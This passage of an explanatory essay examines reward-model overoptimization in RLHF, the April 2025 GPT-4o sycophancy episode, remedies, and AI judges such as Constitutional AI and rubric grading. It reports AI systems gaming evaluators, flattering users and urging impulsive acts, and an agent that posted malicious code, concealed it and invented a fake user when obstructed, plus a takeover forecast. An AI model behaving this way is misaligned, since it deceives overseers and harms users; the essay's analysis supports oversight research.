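| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | over 99% | −3.0 |

With the flaw, choosing the evaluator's top-rated answer out of 100 still helps, but choosing its top-rated answer out of 1,000 is worse than taking one at random. An ordinary accuracy test would hardly reveal the problem, because a thousand random pairs would include only about two answers with invented references. The flaw would therefore lower the evaluator's measured accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points at most.

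Reinforcement learning can get to such answers faster, because they soon stop being rare once a few of them have scored well.

### Endless rallies in Pong

Christiano and colleagues found an early case in their 2017 experiments with games and simulated robots. In most runs they collected comparisons throughout training. In one test they collected them only at the beginning, then trained the system against a predictor that no longer changed. They report that the results were poor and the behaviour sometimes bizarre. In Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

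The comparisons in this test came from a program that always picked the clip with the higher true score, so rater error did not cause the problem. The researchers' explanation is that the system's play changed during training, while the predictor had captured only part of the true score. An untrained player mostly misses the ball, so the early clips probably showed many points being lost and few being won.

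### The gold reward rises and then falls

Measuring how much training is too much would take an enormous number of human ratings, because people would have to judge the policy again and again as it changed. Gao and colleagues replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had built for InstructGPT, and used its scores as the gold reward. They also used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels and used their scores as the proxy reward.

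The researchers then pushed the proxy reward up, by best-of-n sampling in some experiments and by reinforcement learning in others, and tracked both rewards. The proxy reward kept climbing. The gold reward climbed at first, then levelled off and fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two simple curves fitted the gold reward well:

best-of-n sampling: gain = d(α − βd)

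reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β ln d)

The constant α reflects how fast the gold reward rises early on, and β how strongly it later turns back down. Both depend on the reward model. For best-of-n sampling, the gain peaks when d is α/(2β) and returns to zero when d is α/β. Since KL divergence is d squared, the entire gain is gone at four times the KL divergence of the peak. For reinforcement learning, the factor is e², or about 7.4. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the best-of-n peak would come at a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers.

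Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it with up to 60,000. It still fit, which is good evidence for the shape of the curve. They attribute the eventual fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher after extra length has stopped helping.

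Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold reward fell less. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, the reward models did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the result substantially, whereas running through the same comparisons four times made no difference. A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller one's. This last result is tentative because the researchers compared only two policy sizes.

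The biggest limitation is the gold reward. These experiments measure the gap between a small reward model and a large one, but not the gap between raters' choices and what people want. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to place itself so that it only appeared to grasp a ball. A gold model trained on those raters' choices would have given this a high score. Stiennon and colleagues do provide some evidence from people. As they trained summarization policies harder against one reward model, raters at first preferred the new summaries and later liked them less.

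### More accurate evaluators that trained worse policies

Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal error on a fixed test would hold up equally well in training. If that were generally true, a developer could choose the evaluator with the best test score. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov tried this with story writing in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) and often got the opposite result.

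Their gold standard was again a learned model, a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3. They trained it on 21,000 pairs of human-written stories from Reddit, using readers' votes to decide which story in each pair was better. On new pairs, it agreed with the votes 79% of the time. They then used it to label more stories for training two kinds of smaller evaluator. One named the better story immediately, and the other wrote out its reasoning first.

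On a fixed set of human-written stories, the reasoning evaluators agreed with the gold model more often than the evaluators that answered at once, at every size. The researchers then used both kinds to train policies, which repeatedly wrote new pairs of stories for the evaluator to compare. In seven of eight settings with the same evaluator and policy sizes, the policy trained with the evaluator that answered at once reached a higher peak Elo score. Its average lead was 126 points, enough on the usual scale to win about two-thirds of comparisons. The lead exceeded the researchers' margin of error in five settings.

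In one run with a reasoning evaluator, the policy reached 803 Elo and then fell to 501 as training continued. The gold model would be expected to choose the peak version's story over the final version's about 85% of the time. By that point, a policy trained with an off-the-shelf evaluator of the same size, which had received no training on stories, was at 542. The specially trained evaluator scored much higher on the fixed test, and for most of the run it had also produced the better policy. In another experiment, a version of an evaluator from earlier in its training, which was right 79.2% of the time, produced a better policy than a later version that was right 82.3% of the time.

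The two kinds of evaluator also learned by different methods, so these results don't show that reasoning was the cause. Raychev and colleagues suggest that rewarding the reasoning evaluators only for the final verdict may have taught them arguments that happen to work on human stories but fail on a trained policy's stories.

It is also unclear whether people would agree with the gold model's judgements. The gold model came from the same Qwen3 family as the evaluators and, like the quick evaluators that won, chose a story without reasoning, so it may have favoured policies trained by evaluators like itself. When a different and much larger Qwen3 model compared 80 pairs of stories from the policies' best moments, it preferred the policy trained by the quick evaluator 42 times, close to an even split. In one of the settings that the quick evaluator won, 94% of the stories from the policy's peak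 opened with the same line. Someone who asked for three stories would notice the repetition immediately, but when an evaluator compares two stories that begin identically, the opening gives it no reason to prefer either.

The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence against relying on fixed tests than in favor of either kind of evaluator. It also fits the earlier finding that high scores on the first RewardBench could coincide with worse results after training.

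### What repeated human ratings can show

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, came closer to real raters. They took summaries, translations and stories that several people had already rated. In most of their tests they trained no policy. They gave items with higher proxy scores more weight, as a policy under gentle training would, and calculated how the average human rating changed. With K as the KL divergence, they predicted

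gain ≈ A√K + BK

The constant A measures how closely the proxy follows the human ratings, and B corrects for the bend in the gain as selection gets stronger. If B is negative, the gain begins to level off. The formula has the same form as the best-of-n curve, with A in place of α and B in place of −β, though Choi and colleagues derived theirs from theory for small values of K. They estimated both constants from 30% of the items and predicted the gain on the rest. Including B reduced the prediction error by 6% to 34%, depending on the dataset. When GPT-4o supplied the scores, human ratings rose by an average of 0.068 points at a KL divergence of 0.10.

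That is a very gentle push. The main tests went no further than 0.10 and some others went to 0.20, while picking the better of two answers usually amounts to about 0.19. Gao and colleagues had gone as far as 10 with best-of-n sampling. Choi and colleagues also trained a policy with DPO, but a second reward model, rather than people, judged it, and the gain was about half of what ideal reweighting would have given. Their human ratings confirm that a modest push toward higher scores can improve quality, but don't show where the improvement ends.

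### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT markedly more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, along with changes involving users' saved memories and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' feedback, like raters' choices, can favour agreeable answers. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

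The update generally did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations before release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

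The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The user trial was poorly suited to catching this fault. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers and patterns of use, all close to what the new reward measured. A model that has learned to win approval will do well on these measures whether or not its answers have improved. A larger or more representative group of raters would not obviously have fixed the problem, since the added signal came from ChatGPT's own users.

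OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no figures for how much each change contributed, so the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may not have been the main cause. It has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

### How much the remedies help

The 2017 remedy was to keep collecting ratings while the system trained. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) measured its effect over four rounds. In each round, the latest policy wrote new answers to 1,000 requests, a gold model compared them, and the researchers trained a new reward model and then a new policy. Overoptimization tended to shrink each round, but for most versions of the method the gains tailed off after the third. Every version still showed a small amount of overoptimization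 after the fourth.

The best results came from training each reward model on the comparisons from all the rounds so far, instead of only the latest. Starting each new policy from the original model was reliable, though it limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that built on the previous round's policy often failed to recover from early overoptimization. Wolf and colleagues used small models and no human raters, so the number of useful rounds could differ for a large chatbot.

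Gao and colleagues had predicted diminishing returns of this kind. If a developer covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds, with fresh ratings for each, their formula for reinforcement learning gives an extra gain of

βd ln k

Four rounds would bring twice the extra gain of two, and eight would bring three times as much as two. This prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. A small pool of raters can still guide the system, but they have to keep providing fresh ratings.

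A KL penalty requires no extra ratings, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments it did not give a better gold reward at any given distance from the starting model. It only made the policy stop sooner, much as ending training early would have done, though they warn that this result could depend on their training settings. Raychev and colleagues found that weaker penalties worked better over the range they tried. In one set of runs, lowering β (here the penalty strength, not Gao's constant) from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122 Elo. The strong penalty had apparently held the policy back well before the gold reward would have started to fall.

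A developer therefore can't copy a safe setting from someone else's project. The best distance depends on the evaluator and, as Aouad and colleagues argue, on how many comparisons it was trained on. Stiennon and colleagues write that the penalty is also meant to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer. That seems useful in itself, given the stories that all began with the same line.

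Early stopping would have saved 302 Elo points in the run that fell from 803 to 501. That fall was unusually steep. Across the eight matched settings, policies trained with reasoning evaluators lost an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of training, and those trained with the other evaluators lost 60. It is hard to know when to stop, because the proxy reward may still be rising when the gold reward starts to fall. Raychev and colleagues could use a gold model to check the policy every 10 steps, 47 times in all. A developer who asked people for 500 comparisons at each check would need 23,500, more than the whole WebGPT dataset. Checking every 50 steps would cut this to about 5,000, which a large company could afford. But the people checking must be able to notice the fault, and the users in OpenAI's trial of GPT-4o mostly liked the model.

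Using several evaluators helps when they make different mistakes. In the example of 100 answers about sleep, the winner's true quality was about 1.8. Averaging the scores of four equally accurate evaluators would raise it to about 2.2 if their errors were unrelated, but only to about 2.0 if they shared half of their error variance. Averaging would not correct a flaw that all four shared, such as giving 10 points for invented references. If at least one evaluator lacked the flaw, taking the lowest of the four scores would be safer than averaging, because that evaluator's score could keep such an answer from winning.

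Wolf and colleagues report that simply averaging evaluators brought limited improvements in earlier work, but they describe more cautious ways of combining them as promising. In their own experiments, pooling the comparisons from every round had the largest effect. Evaluators trained on the same raters' choices tend to share those raters' mistakes, so collecting new data probably helps more than training another evaluator on the same data.

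### Christiano's warning, and the case for ordinary use

Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, now heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. In November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes him as saying that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, by which he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people could no longer stop them. He put the chance at roughly even if development continues as fast as possible.

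*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Christiano and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called RLHF a temporary band-aid. They argued that training rewards a system for getting a high score, which is different from teaching it to help people, and that systems are learning to game the grading as they become more capable.

Christiano's example was an agent built on Anthropic's Claude, which the UK AI Security Institute had been testing. To complete a task, the agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a code-sharing site. When people obstructed it, it hid what it had done and invented a second user to support its request. The example does not show that training on human ratings caused this behaviour. It is more relevant to a gap in the earlier research, because Gao and colleagues' models were too weak to manipulate an evaluator deliberately, and they cautioned that their curves might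 not hold for models that could. An agent able to deceive software maintainers might also be able to deceive the people whose ratings serve as the gold standard.

The forecast depends on much more than learned evaluators, including how quickly AI improves and how well companies protect their models from theft. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano as expecting that better graders, and fixes for the ways systems cheat on their rewards, will help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

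Human judgments give direct evidence that training against a learned evaluator can work for everyday requests. Raters preferred summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' best policy to human-written ones about 65% of the time, even after an adjustment for length. Raters gave 45% of the policy's summaries a perfect score, compared with 23% of the human-written ones. The researchers used a KL penalty and stopped well short of the highest evaluator score they could have reached. A developer can do the same with notes to neighbours, because nobody needs the best possible note. The developer can also collect new ratings whenever the policy has changed a lot, and test it on something other than the approval it was trained to win.

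That is a good case for trusting the sixth premise when training is moderate and mistakes are easy to see. The case is weaker when users act on an answer before anyone notices the fault. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI acknowledged that people had begun to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. It could restore the old model in a day, but it could not undo any impulsive decisions the new model had already encouraged.

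## AI judges, written rules and a still smaller pool of people

A developer who must keep collecting new ratings as the policy changes has a strong reason to get them from an AI judge. People write rules describing a good answer, and a language model grades answers against those rules. Unlike the AI critics that help human raters find flaws, an AI judge gives the verdict itself. The developer then needs fewer people, and each of them influences far more answers.

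### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) described how Anthropic trained a model to avoid harmful answers without any human ratings of harm. They wrote 16 principles for choosing between answers, as part of what they called a constitution. Under one principle, the AI judge had to choose what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say.

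The researchers started with an assistant that they had trained on human ratings to be helpful, even with harmful requests. They gave it 182,831 prompts meant to provoke bad answers. People had written about 42,500 of these, and a language model had written the rest. In one example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi and the assistant recommends an app. The assistant then gets an automatic instruction to criticise its answer, and it responds that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. After a second instruction to rewrite the answer, it advises against the hacking. The researchers ran this cycle four times for each prompt, each time with a principle drawn at random, and trained a new model to imitate the revised answers. The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revised answers were still generally less harmful.

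The second stage works like ordinary RLHF, except that a language model compares the answers for harmfulness. The new model wrote two answers to each prompt. The judge model read both, along with one principle, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each answer. They mixed these 182,831 comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, fitted one reward model to all of them, and trained the policy against it. People still supplied about 43% of the comparisons.

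Raters found the finished model less harmful than one trained on human ratings of harm, at a similar level of helpfulness. Part of this gain probably comes from a change in the raters' instructions. Anthropic's earlier raters had picked the less harmful answer, which taught the older model to dodge sensitive questions. In the new tests, raters had to prefer an answer that explained its objection over one that dodged, so they were judging the older model by a standard it had not been trained to meet.

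That change also shows the method's main practical advantage. Under RLHF, Anthropic would have needed new human ratings to discourage dodging. With an AI judge, it could rewrite the principles and rerun the comparisons. The researchers did this when they found that too much training made the policy harsh, or led it to tell most people who sent harmful prompts that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". The new wording seemed to help, but the underlying problem was overoptimization, which an AI judge does not prevent.

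### Scoring a medical answer against written criteria

A principle that applies to every prompt can't say what dose of a medicine is right. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave each prompt its own list of criteria, each with a weight. A judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and

score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all the criteria

One prompt describes a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. According to the reference answer, a standard formula gives a dose of 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but doctors should start with about 150 because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The table applies shortened versions of the paper's criteria to two invented answers. The first says only to give about 150 mEq. The second works through the formula with the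 patient's details and recommends the full 780.

| Criterion | Weight | "About 150 mEq" | "780 mEq", with the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 1.0 | no | yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Explains why the first dose is only a partial correction | 0.7 | no | no |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then reduces the dose | 0.7 | no | no |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | no | yes |
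| Notes that the condition is severe and calls for caution | 0.3 | no | no |
| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 | no | no |
| Score | 5.3 in total | 19% | 32% |

The dangerous answer gets the higher score. A full and careful answer would score higher than both, so a policy trained for long enough might still learn the right dose. But the weights let a correct calculation make up for a wrong recommendation, which the person who set them surely didn't intend. Gunjal and colleagues found that such weighted sums can be brittle. They got their best results overall when they showed the judge the whole list and let it weigh the items itself to give a single score from 1 to 10.

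GPT-4o, rather than a doctor, wrote the bicarbonate criteria from the reference answer, as it did for about 20,000 medical prompts. To test whether criteria written by people work better, the researchers used HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations for which physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria. They trained a small Qwen model on 3,500 of the conversations and tested it on another 1,000.

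| What the judge had during training | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| No criteria | 23.9% |
| A reference answer but no criteria | 31.7% |
| Criteria a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Criteria physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Criteria a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The physicians' criteria did about as well as the ones a model wrote from a reference answer. Expert knowledge still mattered, but a single good answer seems to have provided most of it. The scores may be too high for every method that used criteria, because GPT-4o mini graded the answers both in training and in the main tests. Training with criteria also beat training without them by up to 7% in relative terms on a separate test of multiple-choice science questions, which needed no AI judge.

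Developers can combine written criteria with other signals. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes work that used automatic checks for questions with a known answer and written criteria for open-ended ones, and got better results with both than with either alone. Criteria can also penalise faulty reasoning that reaches the right number, which a check of the final answer would miss.

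OpenAI has also used a mixture for ChatGPT, including automatic checks, users' thumbs-up ratings and paid raters. The accounts of its training don't give the proportions, so they don't show how much of ChatGPT's behaviour depends on raters.

### What gets easier, and what moves elsewhere

AI judges largely solve the problem of cost. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had three inexpensive language models each apply criteria to answers 5,003 times. The cheapest model cost roughly $2 and the most expensive roughly $20. Paying a person the lowest rate Meta paid its raters, at a minute per verdict, would have cost about $2,300.

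Consistency improves too. The two AI models that judged summaries for Gehrmann agreed with each other more often than human raters had in the original dataset (89% against 73%). Using AI judges also removes the incentive to rush that comes from paying human raters a fixed sum per comparison.

The third premise, that raters can tell good answers from bad ones, now depends on both whoever writes the criteria and the judge. The writer has to know that 150 mEq is the right dose, and the judge has to recognise whether an answer recommends it. Checking an answer against a criterion is easier than judging the whole answer, but judges still get it wrong fairly often. On HealthBench criteria, the three models in Rao and Callison-Burch's study agreed with the majority of human raters 70% to 80% of the time.

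Representation likewise comes to depend heavily on who wrote the rules and what the judge learned in its own training, and no longer on whether 40 raters resemble the users. Reward models keep some of the leanings of their starting models, and an AI judge probably does too. Li and colleagues point out that developers usually train AI judges to give a single verdict, such as the majority's choice, which erases minority views even when the training data contained them.

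### When a judge may replace raters

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a way to decide whether an AI judge is good enough to use instead of people. The test needs at least three raters and between 50 and 100 examples.

Suppose that Ana, Ben and Chloe have each compared the same 100 pairs of answers, and so has an AI judge. The developer sets Ana's choices aside and checks, for each pair, whether she or the judge agrees better with Ben and Chloe. Ties count for both. The judge might do at least as well as Ana on 80 pairs, and Ana at least as well as the judge on 85. The developer then repeats this with Ben and with Chloe left out. The judge beats a person if

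judge's share > person's share − ε

by a statistically convincing margin, and it passes the test if it beats at least half of the people. The allowance ε (epsilon) reflects the fact that a judge is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts. A judge can therefore pass while doing somewhat worse than the experts it would replace.

They tried six models from 2024 or earlier on ten datasets. On nine of these, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. But results varied within datasets. In describing photographs of skin lesions, every model tested passed on colour but struggled with shape. In rating emotional support for queer teenagers, all the models passed on sensitivity and all failed on four of the other nine qualities, often ones that called for more emotional intelligence.

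Every model failed on MT-Bench, in which experts compare a user's conversations with two different chatbots. This exception is worrying because MT-Bench is the closest of the ten tasks to what raters do in RLHF. But the dataset was small, and the experts agreed with each other only 66% of the time, which makes the test hard to pass. Current models might also do better.

The test can reward a judge for repeating the raters' mistakes, a limitation that matters more for training than for research. Calderon and colleagues prove that, when the task is to choose among options, the ideal judge by their measure always predicts the majority's choice. If most raters prefer a confident answer with the wrong dose, a judge that also prefers it gets full marks. Calderon and colleagues also warn that a judge can pass because the raters were careless, and advise researchers to report how well the raters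 agreed.

An AI judge can also pass the test when it is compared with very few people. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) reports using the test to justify an AI judge by comparing it with three graduate students on 120 questions. The judge beat two of the three. That was probably enough for the task, which was to check answers against a correct one, but three people would be a very small basis for a judge of tact or medical advice.

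### Judges that make the same mistakes

Forty raters make some of their mistakes independently, so a reward model can average those mistakes out. Using several AI judges brings less of this benefit because their mistakes overlap heavily. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The overlap was greater for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

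An AI judge that shares a model's mistakes will mark them as correct. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), Alibaba's largest Qwen2.5 model judged answers without an answer key. It marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as right and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher when the same questions were multiple choice (51% against 41%). Judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for the models' accuracy. In Constitutional AI, the judge and the model being trained came from the same developer, so training could in principle reinforce their shared mistakes.

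Switching to a different kind of judge doesn't seem to help much. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested Jev, a model that returns only probabilities, with no written reasoning. In the cases where Jev was most confident but wrong, the three language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if their mistakes were independent. Some of these "mistakes" may be flaws in the human labels. On most of the graded scales, nearly all the judges were stricter than the human raters, perhaps because the raters followed unwritten conventions.

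Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why mixing developers brings so little. If two judges wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their mistakes have a correlation of ρ, then

share of false claims both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two AI judges each accept 20% of false claims and their mistakes are independent, both will accept 4% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured within model families in one of their tests, both would accept 9.8%. Choosing judges from different families lowered the correlation to 0.26, which would reduce the figure to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but reducing each judge's error rate to 15% would reduce it to 6.8%.

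Their measurements, on 15 open models, fit this pattern. They trained simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one kind of classifier, two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for two models from different families. With another kind, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. They also cite a finding that nine leading AI judges provide about as much information as two independent votes. In the formula for effective sample size, nine votes count as two when their correlation is about 0.44.

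A developer can catch some shared mistakes without any human labels. Gorbett and colleagues give each judge a claim and its opposite separately, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two judges accept both claims, they have certainly made the same mistake. This check misses judges that are consistently wrong, accepting the false claim and rejecting the true one.

### Judging research proposals

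Some expert judgments are hard to turn into criteria. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models, given two proposals for AI safety research, could tell which one experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four researchers scored each set of proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.

Even the researchers found this hard. Before discussion, they agreed an estimated 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The estimate rose to 68% for revised scores that a researcher felt strongly about. To get a usable test, Baig and colleagues kept only strong preferences with a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale. That left 92 pairs, on which they estimate another researcher would agree 77% of the time.

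The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of pairs. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so even this score is barely distinguishable from guessing. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which do very well on general tests of AI agents.

Fable 5 did better, at 69%, when the two proposals answered different questions. When both answered the same question, models may have given too much weight to how directly each one answered it. A commenter on a forum post about *TASTE* objected that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that Fable 5 had done little reasoning and could not search the web. More effort might raise both scores, but for now a developer who replaced these researchers with an AI judge would lose most of what they know.

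### Rules that outsiders can read

Bai and colleagues argue that written rules make a developer's aims easier to inspect, and that a developer can't avoid choosing some principles, even if it leaves them hidden or implicit. Anyone can read 16 principles in a few minutes, but nobody can read tens of thousands of published comparisons and work out the aims behind them. A doctor who saw the bicarbonate criteria could point out that the weights reward a dangerous answer, and the developer could correct them that afternoon. The doctor would have little chance of finding the same flaw by reading the comparisons behind a reward model.

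Written rules also concentrate influence. The judge applied each of the 16 principles to about 11,400 comparisons on average, while each of InstructGPT's raters supplied about 830 rankings. Other ratings mostly outweigh one rater's mistake about a pair, but the judge applies a badly worded principle thousands of times. Bai and colleagues chose their principles in what they call a "fairly ad hoc" way for research, and wrote that a larger group of stakeholders should redevelop them. A public consultation could do this, but the method doesn't require one.

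Readers learn less from the rules when the rules leave more to the judge. The principle about a wise and friendly person is easy to read, but it hardly settles what such a person would say about moving a widowed mother into a care home. That depends on the judge's training, which readers can't learn from the principle. A criterion that requires 150 mEq leaves the judge very little to decide. But HealthBench needed 48,000 criteria to cover its 5,000 conversations, and few outsiders will read them all. If the developer has published the criteria, outsiders can at least look up those for a particular conversation and object to them.

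Bai and colleagues also acknowledge that a developer who needs less human feedback may release a system that people have hardly observed. Raters who read thousands of answers can notice faults that nobody told them to look for, as some of OpenAI's expert testers did when they sensed that the sycophantic GPT-4o was slightly off. An AI judge whose criteria didn't mention flattery might have given the same answers full marks.
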